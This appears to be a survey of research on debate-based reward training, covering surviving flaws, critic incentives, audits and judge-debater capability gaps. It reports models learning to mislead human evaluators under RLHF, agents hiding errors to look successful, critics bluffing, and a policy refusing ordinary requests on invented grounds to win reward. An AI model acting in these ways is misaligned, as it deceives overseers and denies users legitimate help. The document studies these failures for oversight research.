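*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to using debate verdicts as reward labels for training an answer-generating model. In one version, GPT-3.5 plays several people with different backgrounds, such as ages 20, 40 and 60, who discuss a topic for five rounds. GPT-3.5 also acts as a referee and scores each statement for social bias from 0 to 10. Each preference pair contains a statement that scored above 3 and a less biased one. A reward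 model is trained on at least 5,000 pairs, and its scores are then used to train a different, smaller language model by reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested four such policies on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. Accuracy was between 59.3% and 63.4%, which was 3.3 to 4.8 points higher than with ordinary RLAIF and 0.5 to 2.1 points higher than with supervised training on examples. When each policy generated its own discussions instead, its responses were generally more biased. This doesn't show that using a separate model for the discussions is better, since GPT-3.5 was also the stronger model.

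This experiment has a reward model separate from the policy, but its labels aren't debate verdicts. The referee rates how biased a statement is, not which side is right, and no critic looks for flaws in the policy's answers. The reward model is also trained on speeches from a discussion but then has to score answers to users. The results show that the pipeline can work, but not that an adversarial critic improves the labels.

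Several recent methods use debates in training but take their labels from an answer key. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) pairs correct responses from a discussion with incorrect ones. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) prepares a model for discussions and rewards it for correct final answers. In *MADA-RL* (2026), a critic gets a larger reward for a correct answer when most of the models it is checking got the question wrong. These methods may produce better reasoners, but they can't train on questions without an answer key.

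A limited search of research preprints found no study that used win-or-lose verdicts from adversarial debates to train a separate answer-writing policy, either directly or through a reward model trained on those verdicts.

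## Flaws that the debaters do not expose

Training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, so a policy can learn to write flawed answers that survive debate even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Flaws that the critic exposes lower the policy's reward and become rare, so the flaws that remain are increasingly those that nobody exposes.

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, 30% have an obvious flaw and 10% have a hidden one. After a debate, the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously flawed ones and 80% of those with a hidden flaw. In a crude model of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its acceptance rate.

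| Stage | Correct | Obvious flaw | Hidden flaw | Wrong answers that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 28% |
| After one round | 83.1% | 4.6% | 12.3% | 61% |
| After two rounds | 87.9% | 0.5% | 11.6% | 77% |

As the policy improves, the judge accepts a growing share of its wrong answers, because almost all the wrong answers that remain have a flaw that the debaters do not expose. These flaws become rarer in this example because the judge accepts correct answers slightly more often than answers with hidden flaws, but about 5% of answers still have one after ten rounds. If the judge accepted the flawed answers more often than correct ones, they would come to dominate, like the rare favoured style in the earlier arithmetic.

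A flaw can also spread from a few questions to many. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic on a fifth of their data, they found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new questions more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

The lease example can illustrate three reasons why a flaw survives:

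- **The critic doesn't find it.** The policy says that the tenant may leave under clause 14, and the critic overlooks Schedule C, which charges three months' rent.
- **The critic can't convince the judge.** The critic quotes Schedule C, but the judge believes the proposer's claim that it covers only subtenants.
- **The critic has no incentive to raise it.** The policy correctly says that leaving costs three months' rent but cites the wrong clause. The judge rules only on the final answer, so the critic has little to gain from mentioning the clause. The policy may then rely on the same clause in another lease, where it leads to the wrong answer.

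### Flaws that the critic misses

Elasky and colleagues tested untrained critics on logic puzzles and found that they endorsed wrong solutions far more often than they invented faults in correct ones. Mistakes on these puzzles came mostly from accepting the proposer's framing of the problem, while mistakes on code came mostly from taking shortcuts. A critic that starts from the proposer's explanation may check whether each step follows without checking whether the explanation fits the problem.

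*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives examples from a system in which one language model reviews another's solutions. The weakest reviewer often restated the solution in polished language and declared it correct. A judge could easily mistake this for an independent check. In one case, a reviewer rejected the correct answer, 17, for a false reason, and the solver changed it to 7. The researchers chose these examples for clarity, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

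A critic with the same weights as the policy may share its misconceptions. If the policy hasn't learned that a later schedule can override a clause, the critic probably hasn't either. The critic can still catch some of the policy's mistakes, since the debaters that Elasky and colleagues tested were all better at checking solutions than producing them.

Using a critic from another company may help less as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Even a critic with different knowledge can fail to locate the error in an obfuscated argument.

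### Flaws that the judge doesn't believe

Google DeepMind ran a test that partly separates finding a flaw from convincing the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both proposer and critic, the critic's reward levelled off early. To find out whether the critic could do better, they froze the model that wrote the solutions and trained only the critic, this time using the true labels. They tried two rewards:

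1. The critic classified a solution as correct or incorrect and earned a reward if it was right.
2. The critic argued to the usual frozen judge and earned a reward if the judge reached the true verdict.

With the first reward, the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including solutions to problems outside its training set. With the second, its reward rose only slowly. The critic could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers but had much more trouble getting the judge to recognise them.

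Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to give the critic a clear learning signal, or may have changed its first assessment too rarely. They left finding the cause to later work and did not examine the critic's arguments in detail. They also warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable.

Unlike a critic in an ordinary debate, the critic in the persuasion task had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, so its slow progress doesn't measure how often the judge ignored a real flaw. The critic also learned from true labels, which developers wouldn't have on the questions where they need debate. Without them, a critic might struggle to recognise wrong answers.

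The judge had to rule on whether the final answer was correct, which may explain some of the difficulty. A solution with a mistake in the middle can still end with the right number, so even after the critic exposed the mistake, the judge might have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues note that this removes some of the advantage debate is supposed to offer, because checking one disputed step is no longer enough.

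If the judge ruled on the reasoning, an error in a single step would decide the verdict, but correct answers that contain a harmless slip would also be penalised. Developers would have to decide whether to train for correct answers or for error-free reasoning.

### Flaws that the critic has no reason to raise

The rules of a debate can prevent debaters from raising a whole class of flaws. In the coding experiments, Elasky and colleagues told the debaters not to argue about running time or memory, because the verdict concerned only whether the program produced correct output. That rule is sensible for measuring label accuracy, but training a policy under it would not penalize programs that are too slow to use.

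The standard of proof for objections can also keep a critic from exposing a flaw. On one logic puzzle, the critic noticed that the proposed grid repeated the whole input pattern in a second place, which a training example of the same size did not do. It dropped the objection because it couldn't work out what the correct cells should be, and endorsed the grid. The judge noticed the repetition independently and rejected the grid, but a weaker judge might have trusted the endorsement.

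Rewards can also discourage a critic from pointing out a flaw. Suppose a critic is trained with the rewards that Elasky and colleagues proposed. If it objects to an answer, it gets +1 if the judge rejects the answer and −1 if the judge accepts it. If it agrees with the answer, it gets 0 if the judge accepts the answer and −1 if the judge rejects it. Suppose also that the critic has found a real but subtle flaw, and that the judge would reject the answer 40% of the time if the critic objects and 10% of the time if it agrees. Objecting earns an average of $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, while agreeing earns $-0.1$. The critic therefore earns more by agreeing, even though objecting would make the correct verdict four times as likely.

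Google DeepMind's reward avoids this problem. The critic's reward is the share of votes against the answer, so it would get 0.4 for objecting and 0.1 for agreeing. However, the critic still has an incentive to choose the most persuasive objection over the most accurate one. If complaining about the problem's wording wins 50% of the votes and pointing out the real flaw wins 40%, the critic will learn to complain about the wording.

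The flawed answer then loses votes for the wrong reason. Correct answers may lose just as many votes to the same complaint, in which case training doesn't teach the policy to avoid the flaw. Google DeepMind's critic learned to quibble over wording, though this rarely won it a majority. The limit on the length of critiques strengthens the incentive to make only the most effective point.

### More convincing without being more correct

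The best evidence for the general pattern in people's judgements comes from older models trained without debate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, without instructing the models to mislead.

For the passages, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, the researchers watched people check code and found that these people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the answer key. Human evaluators then had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program to judge answers from before and after training.

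| Training | Rise in human approval, in points | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. The wrong answers had become harder to recognise. The models' arguments became more consistent, their invented evidence became more believable, and their incorrect programs became harder to read. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't putting in less effort.

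When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models were correct more often, and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The experiment used small models and evaluators under time pressure, so the effect may differ in size for current systems. It also had no critic to point out the invented evidence or suggest a harder test.

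### When the evaluator sees only part of the evidence

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically why an evaluator with partial information can reward the appearance of success. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software while a person sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a blank log may mean that the installation failed or that the agent never tried.

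Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, doing nothing is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −3, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −4 because it is harder to repair. If half of attempts succeed, an agent that leaves errors visible has a true average value of $0.5\times6-0.5\times3=1.5$, while one that hides them averages $0.5\times6-0.5\times4=1.0$.

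When the log is blank, the evaluator assigns a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it did nothing, so it values a blank log at −1. It therefore estimates that hiding errors is worth $0.5\times6-0.5\times1=2.5$, and training favours hiding errors over the honest approach.

Lang and colleagues define two errors. If $G(s)$ is the true value of what happened and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ is the value the evaluator infers from what they see, then

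$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)), \qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

$E^+$ measures how much the evaluator overestimates the result, and $E^-$ how much they underestimate it. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average $E^+$ and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than those of the policy with the highest $J$. It shows overjustification if its average $E^-$ and its $J$ are both lower than that policy's. An overjustifying policy reduces underestimation at the expense of the task, for example by filling the log with details that nobody wants.

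Their theorem concerns a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason follows from the definitions. For any policy, averaging over what happens gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\overline{E^+}-\overline{E^-}$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must also be larger, so this policy has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

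The definitions don't require the policy to intend anything or to understand the evaluator. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that they deliberately chose a definition based on trial and error. He compares deceptive inflation to a child who sweeps dirt under the couch when asked to clean the house. Overjustification is like the child carrying a broom through the living room so that the parents watching television there notice the cleaning.

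Debate gives the judge more evidence. In the software example, a critic could point out that the log lacks a confirmation message. But the policy can still be rewarded for an answer whose flaws the critic doesn't mention. It may also write long, defensive answers to prevent objections. These could satisfy the judge but be less useful.

The theorem doesn't directly cover debate training. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy that looks best. A critic that changes during training violates the first assumption.

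Developers can't always correct for this blind spot, even when they know exactly what the evaluator sees and believes. Lang and colleagues prove that several different sets of values can still explain the same feedback. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can't tell from the feedback whether the evaluator would value the two cases equally. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three.

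### Training the critic alongside the policy

A critic trained alongside the policy gets more practice at finding a flaw as the flaw becomes more common. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and they concluded that training the critic was essential. But untrained critics helped in Arcadia Alignment's selection experiment, which applied less optimization pressure.

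Training the critic works less well for rare flaws. If one answer in 500 has a particular flaw, the critic sees few examples of it during training, and it learns nothing from them if it never raises the right objection.

Joint training also doesn't make the judge more willing to accept a true objection. It rewards the critic for whatever persuades that judge. When Google DeepMind weakened the judge, partly by switching off its reasoning, the critic often bluffed. Training can't fix a rule that gives the critic no reason to raise a flaw, because a better-trained critic would only follow the rule's incentives more reliably.

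### Auditing samples with a stronger judge

Developers can keep a stronger judge out of training and have it check a sample of answers. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the answer-generating model is probably exploiting the training judge.

An audit can find a rare flaw if the sample is large enough. If a fraction $f$ of answers have the flaw and the auditor recognises it with probability $d$, the probability of finding it at least once in $n$ answers is $1-(1-fd)^n$. With $f=1\%$ and $d=50\%$, auditing 600 answers gives a 95% chance of finding it. If the auditor has the same blind spot as the training judge, $d$ may be close to zero, and a larger sample then helps little.

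Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show both outcomes in training without debate. They used gpt-oss-120b as a strong reference judge to label data for training smaller judges, then trained policies against those smaller judges. The reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 new requests but gave them no rewards directly, so it acted much like an auditor.

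Policies trained against the smaller judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned almost the maximum reward, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this fall but didn't prevent it. An audit would have caught the failure.

Other judges reasoned before scoring and had learned from the reference judge's reasoning. Policies trained against them scored well with both their training judge and the reference judge, and their scores from the reference judge rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies. It consistently refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and presented the refusals as correct, and the reference judge gave these useless answers high scores.

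This policy also fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. However, GPT-4.1 and the reference judge both come from OpenAI, so they aren't fully independent. Policies trained from two other starting models did less well with GPT-4.1.

Whether the training judge learned the reference judge's reasoning seems to have mattered. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges on the reference judge's scores but not its reasoning. At the smaller of two judge sizes, these judges agreed with the reference judge almost as closely as those trained on its reasoning, at 85.1 compared with 85.9 out of 100. But when policies were trained against these judges, their scores from the reference judge fell, so an audit would have exposed them. Measuring agreement on a fixed set of answers wouldn't have revealed this difference.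 The result suggests that developers shouldn't teach the training judge to reason like the auditor.

People who read the outputs easily caught the invented refusals, but they may miss subtler flaws. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples can be misled like any other evaluator. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models that learned to mislead through ordinary training.

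An auditor therefore needs better evidence as well as greater ability. If it reads only the original debate, it lacks any information the critic left out. Developers could give it the complete source documents, harder program tests or a new critic. Lang and colleagues suggest similarly combining many evaluations that use few resources and partial information with a few that use more resources and all the information.

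### Refreshing the judge

Developers can also replace the judge during training, or retrain it on flaws that audits have found. If the reward drops sharply under the new judge, the policy may have been exploiting a weakness in the old one, or the new judge may be stricter.

The software example shows why updating the judge can help. Once the evaluator learns that the agent always hides errors, it can infer failure from a blank log. The apparent value of hiding errors then falls from 2.5 to its true value of 1.0, below the 1.5 for leaving them visible, so training no longer favours hiding them. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, but they call this unrealistic.

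A judge may miss the problem even when its instructions describe it. Liu and colleagues changed the reference judge's instructions several times, including to target the misleading refusals, but the judge still failed to recognise them. A newer model might do better, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that language-model judges favour models similar to themselves, so a new judge from the same family as the policy could be lenient towards the same mistakes.

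Retraining the judge requires correct labels for the answers that fooled it. An auditor can supply these labels, but only for flaws the auditor recognises. Once developers train the judge on an auditor's labels, they need another auditor, because the policy may learn to satisfy both the judge and the first auditor.

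## How capable the debaters must be relative to the policy

The main reason to want strong debaters is that a critic can only point out flaws it recognises. In Shah's recipe, the debaters are ideally about as capable as the policy, and often they are the same system. If the policy is stronger than the critic, it can make mistakes that the critic can't recognise, and training on the verdicts rewards those mistakes. For example, a policy that can trace a cross-reference through four schedules of a lease may make a mistake in the third, which a critic that loses track after two won't notice.

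Debaters may not need to be exactly as capable as the policy, because finding a mistake is usually easier than avoiding it. The models that Elasky and colleagues tested solved 60% to 74% of the tasks on their own but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. A slightly weaker model might therefore still make a useful critic. It is unclear how much weaker it could be, because every critic in that experiment was the same model as the proposer.

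A critic stronger than the policy should do better still. Developers who train a small model to save money in deployment may already have such a critic, but those training their most capable model can at best use a critic as capable as the policy.

### Three gaps

The parity claim is about the gap between the critic and the policy. Two other gaps affect the labels in different ways.

Developers want a critic that is much more capable than the judge and not much less capable than the policy. If the critic knows nothing that the judge doesn't, debate adds little, as happened in two of Elasky and colleagues' five main pairings.

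The gap in ability between the proposer and the critic affects whether the debate is balanced. A much stronger proposer can persuade the judge to dismiss a valid objection, while a much stronger critic can get correct answers rejected. Equal ability doesn't guarantee balance, because the rules can favour one role. Google DeepMind's proposer and critic shared weights, yet the critic won almost every debate until the team limited the length of the critiques.

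When the policy's answer opens the debate, the policy is also the proposer, so a critic weaker than the policy both misses flaws in the answer and loses arguments. When the policy is a separate, larger model, two small debaters can be evenly matched, but they still won't mention flaws in its answer that neither of them can detect.

### Stronger authors and stronger critics

The clearest evidence for the parity claim comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained five language models of increasing ability on examples written by people. Each model learned to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. The experiment involved no debate or reinforcement learning.

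People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in more than 30% of the strongest model's. Part of that difference is because the strongest model writes better. But, as the parity claim predicts, a given critic was less likely to write a helpful criticism of a stronger model's summary, even among summaries in which people had found a flaw.

The stronger models were also better critics, and their criticism improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise, so they did better when each model criticised its own work. The pattern was less consistent on artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to consider the pattern fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning both to answer and to criticise. That is a serious gap in the evidence,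 because such training rewards the policy for answers that withstand criticism.

Debaters as capable as the policy may also not be enough, because a critic with all of the policy's knowledge can still fail to say what is wrong. The models seemed to have information about flaws that they didn't put into words, and this gap showed no clear sign of shrinking in the larger models.

Another of their tests suggests that the critic may not have to be better than the judge. People wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and other people looked for flaws with or without eight criticisms from the strongest model. They found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without them, even though the model's criticisms were substantially less likely to be helpful than human-written ones. A critic that is worse than the judge overall can still help if it notices different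 things and the judge can discard its bad suggestions.

### Judges that face newer models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap between the debaters and the judge. One model argued both sides of a question and another judged. The judge won if it picked the right side. They gave each model separate Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for judging and for debating. With a judge rated $E_J$ and debaters rated $E_D$, the judge's chance of winning is

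$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_D-E_J)/400}}$$

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots.

On general-knowledge questions, more capable judges won more often, but more capable debaters hardly changed the result. A likely reason is that the honest debater improves along with the dishonest one. This result is mildly encouraging, but less so than the earlier experiments that Michael describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, where stronger debaters made judges more accurate.

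Engels and colleagues also estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the debaters were 400 points above the judge in general ability. Their estimates for the other three oversight games they studied were between 9.4% and 13.5%, but a judge who flips a coin would win 50% of debates and almost none of the other games. The estimated benefit of debate at this gap is therefore close to zero. The estimate is an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Each set of debate questions also had only 20 items.

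The 51.7% already allows for bootstrapping from one generation of models to the next. Splitting a large gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Let $\Delta$ be the total gap in general ability, $n$ the number of steps, and $D$ the final debaters' rating minus the first judge's rating. If both kinds of rating rise one point for each point of general ability, the chance that all the steps succeed is

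$$p(n) = \left(1+10^{(D-\Delta+\Delta/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

When $\Delta=400$ and the game favours judges so much that the final debaters are rated no higher than the first judge ($D=0$), one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%. If judges and debaters of equal general ability are instead evenly matched ($D=400$), one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. In this model, bootstrapping helps only when judging is easier than misleading a judge of the same ability.

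These percentages support Google DeepMind's preference for keeping the gap between debaters and judge fairly small, but they aren't forecasts for its plan. The model treats each generation as a single game that is won or lost, whereas training uses thousands of verdicts, and a policy can learn from them even if many are wrong.

Tests with a judge from the previous generation are rare. The pairings in which Elasky and colleagues' critic helped include one such test, with Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. On its own, the judge solved 28.8% of the logic puzzles, and the debater solved 60.5%. The gap in Google DeepMind's training experiment was narrower than the term "weaker judge" suggests. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own, while the policy started slightly below that and reached about 75% with debate.

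Kenton and colleagues widened this gap artificially by switching off the judge's reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Debate with one critique then protected the judge less well. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer restored the policy's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and one critique. Extra debate can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge, at least when that weakness is limited reasoning. It may help less when the judge lacks the knowledge to follow the argument.

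### Frozen critics in training and in selection

In Google DeepMind's preliminary trials, training with a frozen critic worked no better than training with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues report these trials in one sentence, without figures. The critic may have been weaker than the policy from the start or fallen behind during training. It may also have been strong enough but poor at persuading this judge. A frozen critic isn't necessarily a weak one, so the result is only indirect evidence that the critic must be as capable as the policy.

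The selection experiments seem to contradict this. Arcadia Alignment found that on most questions a prompted critic was enough and optimising it gave no measurable gain.

One explanation is that the critic and the policy were equally capable throughout those experiments. The same model wrote the answers and the critiques, and selection did not change that model. In training, the policy can become more capable than its frozen critic.

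Those experiments may also have hidden the value of a better critic because they put limited pressure on the proposer and averaged over many critiques.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training the same policy against a frozen critic of equal strength, a much stronger frozen critic, and a critic that trains alongside the policy. If the strong frozen critic did as well as the trained one, capability would be the deciding factor. If both frozen critics failed, even a highly capable critic would need practice against this policy and this judge. Giving the frozen critics several attempts per answer would test whether averaging is enough.

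### A policy that outgrows its critic

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions about leases at each of three points in training. Some of its wrong answers have a plain flaw, such as a misread date, and the others have a subtle one, such as a missed exception in another schedule. The critic exposes 85% of the plain flaws and 25% of the subtle ones. The judge rejects every answer whose flaw the critic exposes and accepts all other wrong answers, along with 90% of correct ones.

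As the policy improves, it stops making plain mistakes before subtle ones. The final column shows what happens if, before the middle stage, developers replace the critic with one that exposes 60% of subtle flaws. The slope is still the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones.

| Stage | Correct answers | Wrong answers with a subtle flaw | Wrong answers accepted, fixed critic | Slope, fixed critic | Slope, replaced critic |
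|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 10% | 21% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 75% | 50% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Late | 85% | 90% | 69% | 0.21 | 0.53 |

With the fixed critic, the slope falls by more than two thirds, even though the critic is as good at finding each kind of flaw as it was at the start. Label accuracy falls much less, from 85.6% to 81.3% and then 81.2%, because the policy gives more correct answers and the judge labels most of those correctly.

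In this example, training slows down but doesn't reverse. Even if every remaining flaw were subtle, the judge would accept 75% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. Training would start to favour a kind of wrong answer once the critic exposed it less than 10% of the time, because the judge would then accept it more often than correct answers. The more capable the policy is relative to the critic, the more likely it is to find wrong answers of this kind.

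Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a limited version of this comparison by having a proposer and a critic from slightly different points in the same training run debate each other. Later proposers won more often against the same critic for roughly the first 40% of training, while later critics did better against the same proposer for only roughly the first quarter. The critic therefore seems to have stopped improving first.

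A higher win rate doesn't show that the policy has begun to get flaws past the critic, because better answers should also win more often. In the lease example, the judge paired with the fixed critic accepts 62% of all answers early in training and 87% late in training. If it had kept accepting only 21% of wrong answers, it would still have accepted 80% of all answers late in training. Developers without an answer key would see only the overall rise.

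### When the critic makes the policy's mistakes

Using the policy as its own critic ensures that the critic is as capable as the policy, but not that it knows anything the policy doesn't. Saunders and colleagues expected a model trained in both roles to know, as a critic, about any mistake it knew about as an author. This shared knowledge doesn't help with misconceptions that the two roles also share.

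Researchers can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. Let $c$ be the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_0$ the share expected by chance from their accuracies. A simple measure of similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

Suppose the policy and the critic are each right on 90% of questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of questions. If the actual figure is 94%, then $\kappa=0.67$, and both are wrong on 7% of questions. The critic, answering alone, would therefore get wrong 70% of the questions the policy gets wrong, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent. It might still catch some of these mistakes when it checks the policy's reasoning, but that is harder when it would have made the same mistake itself.

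*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* refines this measure to also account for the models' confidence and whether they give the same wrong answer. Nine language models judged other models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

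The paper also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, a pattern that held across developers in a comparison of 130 models. A critic as capable as the policy may therefore tend to share its mistakes. However, the researchers tested judges, not critics, and measured similarity with multiple-choice questions. They name debate as a setting for future work, so the effect on critics is still an inference.

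In experiments where a weaker model labelled training data for a stronger one, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more. This relationship was weaker, but still present, after the researchers controlled for the difference in the models' accuracy. If it also holds for debate, a policy with its own weights may learn less from the labels of debaters that are copies of it than from those of equally capable debaters with different knowledge.

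### Shared, separate and refreshed critics

When the critic and the policy share weights, the critic keeps up with the policy's knowledge automatically, but training one role can interfere with training the other. To keep training stable, Google DeepMind used a quarter of the learning rate that it used without a critic, which is one reason the policy took longer to reach its best accuracy with debate.

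Separate weights avoid this interference and let developers start the critic from a different model. But they take more memory, and developers have to make sure the critic keeps up with the policy. A critic that starts out as capable as the policy can fall behind if it learns more slowly, and a smaller critic may stop improving before the policy does.

A third option is to update the critic at intervals and keep it fixed in between, which none of the training runs described so far did. Developers could copy the policy's current weights into the critic. The two models would then have the same knowledge again, but also the same misconceptions, and the copy would have no practice at criticism unless the policy had trained for that too. Developers could instead keep a separate critic and train it on the policy's latest answers before each new stage. The critic would keep its practice and its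 different background, but a small model would still be limited by its size.

How often the critic should be retrained depends on how quickly the policy changes. Developers could have the current policy debate both the old critic and a newly trained one, as Google DeepMind did with critics from nearby points in its training run. If the new critic wins much more often, a person or a stronger judge can read the debates where the two critics led to different verdicts. If those answers have real flaws, the critic should have been retrained sooner. If the new critic wins mostly with false objections, it has become better at misleading the judge, and the old critic is the better source of labels.
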